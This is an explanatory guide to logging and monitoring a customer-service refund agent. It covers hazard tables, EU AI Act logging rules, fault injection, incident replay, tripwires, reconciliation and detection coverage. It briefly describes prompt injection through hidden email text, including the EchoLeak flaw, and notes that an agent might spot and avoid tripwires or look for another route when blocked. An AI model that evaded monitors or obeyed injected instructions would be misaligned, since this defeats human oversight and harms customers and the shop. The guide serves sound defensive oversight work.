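| One false receipt used for many claims | The receipt appears in a second run | Model call, with a hash of the receipt | Hours to a day before the next claims | Later review, every night | The fraud analyst, at 9 a.m. |
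| Parcel sent to the wrong address | The agent changes an order that the customer did not mention | Model call with its text; tool request | Until the van leaves, usually a few hours | Alert | The dispatch desk |
| Customer wrongly refused a refund | The case closes without a refund although the goods arrived | Tool result; outcome, with the reason | Days, until the customer gives up | Later review, every week | The support manager |
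| Hidden instruction in an email | The email contains text that a person could not see | Model call, with the text it received | Seconds, until the next tool call | Blocking check that holds refunds for approval | The refunds supervisor; a security engineer studies the email |

The fourth column largely determines the fifth. An alert about unreturned goods would be inadequate because nobody could answer it within one second. For wrong refusals, a weekly review is enough, and a blocking check would delay thousands of customers for little benefit.

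The reviewer finds gaps by comparing the third column with what the system emits. With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the duplicate refund would be partly visible, and the other five rows would not be visible at all. The trace would show two calls to the refund tool, but not whether they were for the same order. The other five rows need opt-in text, custom fields or non-standard events.

The last column can have gaps too. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often treat an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It asks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in and a way to pass the problem on. The shop should therefore replace "the fraud analyst" with a name, and add a second name to cover holidays.

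The reviewer can also start from each record that the system emits and look for a row in the table that uses it. No row uses the wait for the first piece of a reply. That record may serve another goal, such as a faster service, and it is only a number, so keeping it does little harm. The shop should, however, stop recording the customer's home address on every span if no hazard or metric needs it.

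Wang and colleagues' classification of agent failures is a useful checklist for finding hazards missing from the table. They divide failures within one agent into those of reasoning, action, memory and security, and failures between agents into those of specifying the task, organising the work, communicating and knowing when to stop. The shop's table doesn't cover failures to stop, so it needs another row for runs that never end. The earliest sign would be a missing outcome event after ten minutes.

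### What incident investigators need

After an incident that nobody expected, an investigator has to choose between explanations that may not be in any table. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation and group the possible causes into three kinds:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, its standing instructions or the code of its harness.
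- Contextual factors belong to the situation, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a prompt injection.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply that agents think like people.

Run 7902 probably had all three. The refund rule was incomplete, the customer had two orders with similar numbers, and the agent wrote down the wrong one.

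To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep complete activity logs by default. These would contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including filters, along with any reasoning text, timestamps and identifiers. Investigators also need the system's change log, exact version and settings. After a severe incident, they may need access to the system itself so they can rerun it.

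The third kind of information is about tools, including their state before, during and after the agent used them. Designers could easily overlook tool state. The shop's log for run 7902 includes the refund request for order 1024, but not whether the order page already had a misleading "returned" label when the agent opened it.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway. The two faults might need different repairs. Detailed logs and reasoning text would help to tell them apart, although reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model.

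The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports parts of Ezell and colleagues' list, which they didn't test on a set of real investigations. Wijk and colleagues could correct the first account of the agents' motive because they had the reasoning text. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, which OpenAI would have kept if it had followed the list.

A later proposal, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), puts more emphasis on people. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or breakdowns in oversight. At the shop, a record of roles, delegation and oversight would also show whether anyone had told the manager that it was her decision whether to approve a refund.

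### The legal minimum in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Some high-risk systems stand alone, in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment, and others are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

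Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Other providers have to work out which events are relevant, and a hazard table would be a sensible way to start.

The EU AI Act's *Article 19* also requires providers, who develop a system or have it developed, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for organisations that use a system, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Six months would have been enough for the missing tablet, which took 23 days to come to light, and for Anthropic's incidents,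 which took about three months. But the duty covers only logs under an organisation's control, so a company whose supplier holds the logs should settle access to them in the contract.

None of these logging duties applies yet. Stand-alone systems originally had a deadline of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Commission must also publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale, with a template, by 2 September 2027, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. Providers of stand-alone systems will then have three months to use the guidance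 before their deadline.

The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because customer refunds are not among the listed fields. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants probably would be high-risk.

Two standards may make the duty more specific. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging, with a supporting information model, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. CEN-CENELEC published the European one, prEN 18229-1, as a draft in May (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It covers how to choose events through risk management and which events deployers need, according to VDE, a German engineering association. It also refers to the international standard for help. Neither standard was final on 5 June, when Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international one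 had reached its final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment.

### Storage, delay and personal data

Storage depends heavily on how the shop records prompts, because each model call includes everything still in the agent's context. For a run of 20 calls, storing the whole input every time takes about 210,000 tokens, while storing only the new part takes 20,000. At about four bytes a token, that is roughly 3 terabytes a year compared with 300 gigabytes, and either fits on one large disk. Storing only the new part is enough to reconstruct each input, as long as the harness also records what it removed from the context.

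Recording takes very little time. *Log20* (Zhao, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2017) measured about 1.5 microseconds per log entry with a widely used library. Even 400 entries would add less than a millisecond to run 7902, which took 54 seconds. This delay matters more for fast services. One file system in the study wrote about 2,435 entries per request with its debugging messages switched on, which would take nearly four milliseconds. For an agent, any noticeable delay is more likely to come from blocking checks than from logging.

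Personal data is the harder problem. A customer may explain that a kettle scalded her daughter, or paste in a bank statement to prove a payment. The agent's tools add addresses and past orders to the logs. If the shop stores all of this, a single breach could expose years of conversations, and any employee with access to the logs can read them.

Some companies agree with their model provider that it will store nothing. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that it may then be impossible to fully investigate an incident. For other users, they suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer periods where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases.

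The shop could keep order numbers, amounts and decisions for a year, and the text of messages for 60 days. That would give staff more than a month to investigate a missing tablet after the warehouse reported it. If a customer disputed a refund, staff could keep the text of that run longer. These periods are only examples, and the shop would have to check them against data protection law.

### Recording everything or recording selectively

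Supporters of recording everything can point out that the shop can delete an email it turns out not to need, but can't recover one it never stored. Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that failures take longer to resolve when records are missing. Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Be Conservative*, examined 250 failures and found that 57% had left no log of an error that the software could have detected. These took 2.2 times as long to resolve on average.

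Some of those failures may have been harder to resolve anyway. The study also found that 77% of failures showed up as a few recognisable error patterns. This is a good reason to log those patterns, but a much weaker one for logging everything.

Storage costs are not the only reason to record selectively. Trivial records can make important ones harder to find, and recording private text risks a leak, which is as irreversible as a missing record. A company can also mistake having records for having oversight. Anthropic's records contained evidence of an intrusion for about three months before anyone looked for it. But this example also supports recording more, because Anthropic could find the intrusion only by searching runs it had kept.

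Much of the disagreement depends on how well people can predict the questions they will later ask, and how much harm a leak would do. The shop can predict that it will want to compare refunds with returns, so it should always record those order numbers. It is less likely to predict an instruction hidden in white text, which is a reason to keep the emails for a while. For a shop, recording broadly and deleting text early seems better, provided it limits alerts to the few hazards someone can act on. For an agent that handles medical histories, it could well be better to record much less text.

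### Log20 and the value of a record

*Log20* offers a way to calculate which records are worth having. Zhao and colleagues first studied how developers of three large data systems had decided where to put log statements, the lines of code that write log entries. Of the 28,821 changes they found that concerned only log statements, 21,642 added new ones. They take this as a sign that developers often add log statements as an afterthought, presumably after something has failed.

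Log20 chooses the places automatically. It samples a running program to learn which paths through the code are common. It then measures the uncertainty about which path a request took as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of path i. If there are eight equally likely paths, the entropy is three bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one. A log statement reduces the entropy by ruling out some paths. Log20 looks for the set of statements that leaves the least entropy within a budget, such as three log entries per request.

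In HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines, fewer than two log entries per request reduced the entropy from 6.41 bits to 0.91, equivalent to going from about 85 equally likely paths to about two. The developers' own log statements produced 3.87 entries per request, and Log20 needed 0.22 to match them.

The gain in practical use was much smaller. Zhao and colleagues judged whether the logs would help an engineer diagnose 41 real HDFS failures. With the same performance budget, Log20's statements helped in 28 cases and the developers' in 27. In one case that Log20 missed, the engineer needed the size of a file block. Log20 had put a statement in the right place but left out the size, because the program never used it to choose between paths.

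The refund agent would have the same problem. No line of the shop's code compares the refunded order with the returned one, so the good and bad runs follow the same path and Log20 couldn't distinguish them. An agent's decisions depend mostly on text, while the harness repeats the same short loop of calling the model and executing tools. Treating each sequence of tool calls as a path wouldn't help much, because many sequences occur only once and their probabilities are hard to estimate. Log20 also ignores the order of steps, but the shop needs to know whether the agent confirmed the return before or after issuing the refund.

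Entropy is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose 70% of runs have no refund, 29.99% have a proper one and 0.01% have an unauthorised one. The entropy of these three outcomes is about 0.883 bits. Recording whether the agent issued a refund leaves only 0.0013 bits, so a design could eliminate more than 99.8% of the uncertainty and still be unable to tell unauthorised refunds from proper ones.

Choosing records by which explanations they rule out still works, if the choice also takes into account how serious each mistake would be. For the kettle refunds, the shop would look for a record that could distinguish a misread policy from a hidden instruction, and the text of the email is the obvious candidate. Log20 could still be useful for the harness's own code, such as its handling of timeouts and retries, where different faults follow different paths through the code.

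## Testing whether the instrumentation works

The shop's signals may fail in use even if a reviewer finds an event, a check and a named person for every row of its hazard table. Suppose the design includes an alert for any refund above £500. An engineer sets the threshold at 50,000 because she thinks the payment service records pence. It records pounds, so a £600 refund appears as 600 and does not trigger the alert. Even after she corrects the unit, the alert may wait up to 15 minutes in a queue and then go to the mailbox of someone who has left. A reviewer checking the design would miss these faults, because the design does include the alert.

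The presence of logs is also weak evidence that they will help. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, had AI coding agents write 200 applications made up of many small services, then caused 1,615 failures of 13 kinds. The applications wrote plenty of log entries, but only 5% to 14% of the failures left explicit evidence of the fault, depending on which model wrote the code. Giving the coding agents guidance on what to log raised the best result to only 17%.

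The only way to find out is to test. Five tests are useful, and each can miss problems that another would find.

### Injecting known faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see which signals change. The shop would do this in a copy of its system, with a stand-in for the payment service:

1. Choose a fault from the hazard table, and write down which signal should change and by when.
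2. Run the agent on a case without the fault.
3. Run the same case with the fault, changing nothing else.
4. Confirm that the fault took effect.
5. Compare the signals, then repeat the test, because the agent may act differently each time.

Writing down the expected signal beforehand stops people from counting any odd-looking chart as a success. The run without the fault matters because a monitor that flags everything would otherwise pass.

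The fourth step is easy to skip. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used more than 29,000 runs to study messages between agents that get lost, arrive late or lose part of their content. Some runs ended before the planned fault could occur, so they analysed only the 15,882 faults that took effect. When they delayed a handoff between agents by 15 seconds, the measured duration was anywhere from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the fault-free run, because the receiving agent's own work also varied. As a result, the duration often didn't reveal a delay that had occurred.

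In the study of messages, 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate sign. For messages that had lost part of their content, the share was 76.2%. The receiving agent can still read such a message, so it carries on. At the shop, a handoff could lose the line "return not yet received", and the billing agent would have no reason to stop.

Injected faults can be unrealistically easy to detect. *CatchBench* describes an attempt to plant faults in real runs by changing which earlier step a later step depended on. In one set of runs, this change broke a pattern that held in all the untouched runs, so a trivial check for that pattern found every planted fault. *CatchBench* therefore doesn't count scores on these runs as evidence that a detector works.

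Success with injected faults may not carry over to natural ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested statistical monitors that had learned only from healthy runs. The main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, depending on the data set. When applied unchanged to natural failures, the monitors ranked failed runs no better than chance and caught one of three fabricated results. Three cases are very few, but these results are a good reason to add real failures to the test set whenever the team finds them.

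### Delays in multi-agent systems

The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues records traces and injects faults at the same points. It can delay, drop or shorten a message that one agent sends to another, and delay or drop a message that an agent receives. It can make an agent's tools slow, missing, unresponsive or likely to return a malformed result. For model calls, it can simulate a delay, a timeout, a network error, a usage limit or a malformed reply.

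They tested only delays. They used two systems, a small demonstration with a planner and a coder, and ChatDev, in which several agents design, write and test software. Each system attempted 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay in the first model call of the planning phase, and a one-second delay in the handoff from the planner to the coder. They then calculated

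amplification = extra running time / injected delay

In the demonstration, the average amplification was 1.05 for the model call and 1.30 for the handoff, so a one-second delay added little more than a second. In ChatDev, the averages were 48 and 59. Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small delay can cascade through many later steps.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The medians for ChatDev were only 14 and 7, so a few very slow runs must have raised the averages. A delay doesn't change the text that the next agent reads, and agents' running times vary anyway. Without figures for how much the fault-free runs varied, we can't rule out that some of the amplification was chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether the traces would reveal a lost or shortened message, which matters more to the shop.

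The tool doesn't yet compare the faulty and fault-free traces, so engineers have to do it themselves. It also labels each affected span as faulty, which helps engineers study the effects, but they would have to remove the labels before using the traces to test a monitor.

### Measuring how visible a fault is

Borges, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Informed and Assessable Observability Design Decisions in Cloud-native Microservice Applications*, turned fault injection into a way to compare designs. They call a fault f visible in a metric m if a detector's score on that metric during the fault exceeds a threshold α:

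v(f, m) = 1 if score > α, otherwise 0

If the system collects n metrics, the fault coverage of f is the share in which it is visible:

FC(f) = (1/n) × Σ v(f, mᵢ)

Overall fault observability is the share of tested faults visible in at least one metric. A fault with a coverage of 1/3 therefore counts as much as one with 3/3.

They tried this on a demonstration web shop with 20 services, injecting three faults into the service that recommends products. They ran each experiment ten times, for ten minutes each time. For the detector, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish measurements taken during a fault from normal ones, with a threshold of 70% accuracy.

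| Fault | Accuracy from processor use | Accuracy from trace duration | Accuracy from recommendations per minute | Fault coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service stops responding | 83% | 100% | 89% | 3/3 |
| Network loses 15% of packets | 86% | 61% | 42% | 1/3 |
| Network delay of up to 90 milliseconds | 50% | 61% | 43% | 0/3 |

When the shop kept 1% of its traces, two of the three faults were visible, so overall fault observability was 2/3. Keeping 5% made the delay visible too, which raised the figure to 3/3, and used about 3% more processor time. Keeping 10% used about 5% more and revealed no further faults. Updating the recommendation counter more often used about 4% more processor time and made packet loss visible in a second metric, but the delay remained invisible.

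This gives an architect more than intuition to go on, but "visible" is a generous word. The classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same fault, and its training data contained equal amounts of faulty and normal measurements, so guessing would score about 50%. A detector with 70% accuracy could wrongly flag 30% of normal measurements, which would make it useless as an alert. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Accuracy for the delay was 77% with 5% of traces and 70% with 10%, so under a slightly stricter threshold, the design that used more traces would have failed.

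These scores also don't measure how quickly anyone would notice. *Artifact for Service-Level Energy Modeling and Experimentation for Cloud-Native Microservices* (2026) reports that researchers later used the same tool to measure time to detection.

### Replaying past incidents

Engineers can replay the stored events of a past incident through the current monitors and record when the first alert appears. For run 7902, the replay should produce a refusal at 15:20:49, before the payment.

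The monitors must receive the events in the order they originally arrived, with the same delays, and have no access to later information. If a check queries today's warehouse database, it will find the tablet marked as missing, which nobody knew at the time.

*CatchBench* similarly gives detectors the first quarter, half and three quarters of a recorded run, then all of it. It scores each detector by the chance that it ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 660 customer-service runs, no detector reached 0.7 even with the whole run. The results for partial runs are also a little artificial, because a live monitor can't know when a run is a quarter finished.

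A good replay result means little if engineers tuned the monitor on the same incidents. Suppose they try 50 settings on ten past incidents, and each setting is useless in the sense that it catches any incident with a probability of one half. The chance that a given setting catches at least eight of the ten is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. If the settings are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

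1 − (1 − 0.055)^50 ≈ 94%

The engineers would probably choose a monitor that appears to catch at least 80% of incidents, but it would catch half of the next ten. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's claim that its revised monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

Before anyone tunes the monitor, engineers should set some incidents aside for testing, preferably the latest ones. The measured detection rate will be lower and less precise than if they tested on every incident. If the monitor catches six of eight unseen incidents, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. Engineers should also replay the ordinary runs from the same weeks to count false alarms.

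A replay can't show what the agent would have done after an alert or a block. If the current check blocks call 17, the old records of calls 18 to 20 no longer apply, and the agent might have looked for another way to issue the refund.

### Tripwires and synthetic bad runs

Tripwires are harmless items that no legitimate run should touch, so any contact triggers an alert. For example, the shop could create order 9999 for a customer who doesn't exist. If an agent opens it, someone should investigate. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its systems.

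A tripwire that never fires may be broken, so someone has to touch it deliberately from time to time. Even a working tripwire detects only agents that reach it, and a capable agent might recognise that an order is fictitious and avoid it.

Synthetic bad runs test the whole path from event to human response. For example, a script could use a test customer's account at 13:10 to change the delivery address on an order that the customer hasn't mentioned. The van leaves at 14:00. The alert reaches the dispatch desk ten seconds after the change, but the dispatcher is at lunch and reads it at 14:05. The parcel goes to the wrong address even though the event, the monitor and the alert all worked.

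The dispatcher shouldn't know when the test is coming, because an alert with "TEST" in its title shows only that the message arrived. A manager should know, so that she can stop the exercise if a real emergency occurs. The shop must also mark the run as a test somewhere the dispatcher won't look, and exclude the run from its metrics.

Occasional tests can't establish that the response is very reliable. If the shop runs one test a month for a year and staff respond in time to all 12, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 22%. A failed test is more informative, because a single missed alert is enough to show that nobody covers the desk at lunch.

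### Reconciling the log with an independent record

Reconciliation means matching two records of the same activity that different systems produced. Suppose the harness logs 2,960 refunds in a day and the payment ledger has 2,963. The totals differ by only three, but matching the refunds by their identifiers reveals more than three discrepancies.

| | Refunds | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
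| In both records | 2,957 | The harness logged a payment that took place |
| Only in the log | 3 | The payment failed later, or the log entry is false |
| Only in the ledger | 6 | The harness lost the event, or something else used the agent's account |

There are nine discrepancies, and comparing the totals would have hidden most of them. Some may be harmless, such as a refund that the two systems recorded on either side of midnight. The log contains 2,957 of the 2,963 payments, so we can estimate that it is 99.8% complete. There is no outside record to check the agent's notes against, but if they are sent to storage in the same way, the shop is probably losing a similar share of them.

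The ledger has to be independent of the harness, because if the harness writes both the log and the ledger, a single fault could make both wrong in the same way. Even independent records can contain the same mistake. In run 7902, the log and the ledger both show £600 for order 1024, so the shop needs the warehouse's records to find the error.

Dubey tested a related check that uses only an agent's transcript. A program uses the tool results the agent received to recalculate any total the agent states, and confirms that the agent made every required call. Recalculating the totals caught 60% of the failures, and adding the check on required calls raised this to 96%. Neither check flagged any of 63 healthy runs, while a statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. The results were similar on 120 later runs. The tasks had totals and required calls that a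 program could verify, but many of the shop's cases don't. The check would also accept a tool result that was wrong.

### Removing a field

Ablation means removing one kind of record and measuring how much worse diagnosis becomes. The shop could take 20 runs with known faults, give some engineers the full records and others the same records without the agent's notes, and count how often each group finds the cause.

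*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) did this with five language models in place of engineers. In its simulated workflows, one component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record, and a later step updates that record without raising an error. The mistake in run 7902 was similar.

| Removed from the trace | Runs in which the models found the exact step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% to 100% |
| The component's decision | 0% |
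| The data linking references to records | 9% to 66% |
| Tool inputs, results and changes of state | 81% to 100% |

In a related test, the models received only generic fields that fit the OpenTelemetry conventions. They could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the exact step at most 0.5% of the time. A team that tests only whether it can detect failures from its records could therefore conclude that it records enough, yet be unable to explain most of those failures.

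The zero in the table is partly due to the design. The faults came in pairs that differed only in the decision, so no method could have scored above 50% without seeing the decision. But Zhu and Pu found the same pattern in 218 traces of natural failures. The models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases with full text and in none with the text redacted.

With tool data removed, four of the five models were at least as accurate as before. The weakest model's score at least doubled, perhaps because later details had drawn its attention away from the original mistake. The shop could still record tool results, which a person may need for another question, but show the model less at a time.

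An ablation test should also count confident wrong answers. Zhu and Pu gave five models pairs of traces that looked identical but had different causes, and told them to say when the evidence was insufficient. When these traces still contained a lot of detail, two of the models named a single cause every time.

The value of a field depends on who or what uses it. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tested a method for identifying attacks on different agents as part of the same campaign. Removing the timestamps made no difference, because the method gave them no weight, but an investigator trying to establish the order of events would need them. Duplicated fields can also make a removal test misleading. If the order number appears in both the tool request and the payment event, removing just one may have no effect, and a team might wrongly conclude that it can drop both.

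### Detection coverage

Detection coverage is the share of a stated list of faults that the instrumentation reveals. It is useful to measure both real-time and retrospective coverage, because a fault that someone can find in the logs a week later may not be visible in time to stop it. Suppose the shop injects 12 faults, with these results.

| Injected fault | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
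| Refund requested for goods that have not come back | The check refused it and told the supervisor | Timely alert |
| Second request for the same refund after a timeout | The payment service refused it and told an engineer | Timely alert |
| Refund tool returns only errors | The error rate triggered an alert within a minute | Timely alert |
| Run repeats the same lookup without end | An alert fired after ten minutes | Timely alert |
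| Wrong delivery address | The dispatch desk held the parcel | Timely alert |
| £600 refund paid without the manager's approval | The alert went to a former employee | Logs only |
| Customer wrongly refused a refund | The outcome event had the reason, but no alert existed | Logs only |
| Provider switches to another model | The log had the new name, but no alert existed | Logs only |
| Wrong returns deadline saved to memory | The log had the note, but no alert existed | Logs only |
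| Customer returns an empty box | The warehouse recorded a normal return | No trace |
| Order note triggers a payment by the accounting program | The log had an ordinary edit and no payment | No trace |
| Agent gives wrong safety advice | The shop had not stored the message | No trace |

Five faults raised an alert in time to act:

coverage in time to act = 5/12 ≈ 42%

The logs also contain the evidence for those five, so someone who had only the logs could find nine:

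coverage from logs = (5 + 4)/12 = 75%

The shop can use the gap between the two figures to see where alerts or better responses could help. Redirecting the message about the £600 refund would raise the first figure to 50% without any new instrumentation. The shop needs to collect new evidence for the last three faults, for example by weighing returned parcels, reconciling payments with the ledger or storing messages for a while.

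Both percentages depend on which faults are on the list. If the shop added three more broken tools, and each triggered the same error alert, the share of faults detected in time to act would rise to 8/15, or 53%, although the instrumentation had not improved. Both percentages also count a serious fault the same as a trivial one. The shop should therefore publish the list with the percentages, along with the number of false alarms on ordinary runs.

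Even a score of 100% would not show whether the monitors catch faults that nobody listed. The people who write the list often design the monitors too, so they are likely to overlook the same things in both. It helps to have someone who hasn't studied the monitors suggest some of the faults. The shop can also compare the list with later incidents. If only four of the next ten incidents involved listed faults, the list missed much of what goes wrong, though this comparison leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered.

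Coverage can also fall without any change to the monitors. Dubey trained a monitor on one model's runs and then used it on another model doing the same tasks. The monitor ranked runs no better than chance and flagged 75% of the healthy ones. It worked much better after training on the new model's runs. The shop should therefore repeat its tests after a change of model, prompt or tool.

### Questions for an engineering team

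A manager can ask for the results of these tests without reading code. A diagram or a tidy dashboard is not a sufficient answer to any of the questions below.

| Question | Evidence that would count as an answer |
|---|---|
| Which faults have you injected, and what happened? | A dated list with the expected signal, the actual signal, proof that each fault took effect and results from runs without it |
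| Can you stop the most harmful action in time? | Times from a test for the event, the alert, the response and the stop, compared with the moment when the action becomes irreversible |
| Who answered the last unannounced test alert outside office hours? | A name and a response time from the paging system |
| Would you catch the last serious incident today? | A replay using only the information available then, and results for incidents that nobody used to tune the monitor |
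| How do you know that the log is complete? | The latest match with an independent record, with an explanation for every discrepancy |
| Can you explain a bad action as well as detect it? | Diagnoses of known faults by someone who did not know the answers, with and without the main fields |
| How many alerts are false? | The number of alerts in an ordinary month and what staff concluded about each |
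| What is your detection coverage? | Both percentages, the full list of faults, who wrote it and which later incidents were not on it |
| Do these results apply to the system you run now? | The versions of the model, prompt, tools and monitors in the test, next to those in use |
| What can you not detect? | A written list of faults that left no trace, with a decision about each and the name of the person who made it |
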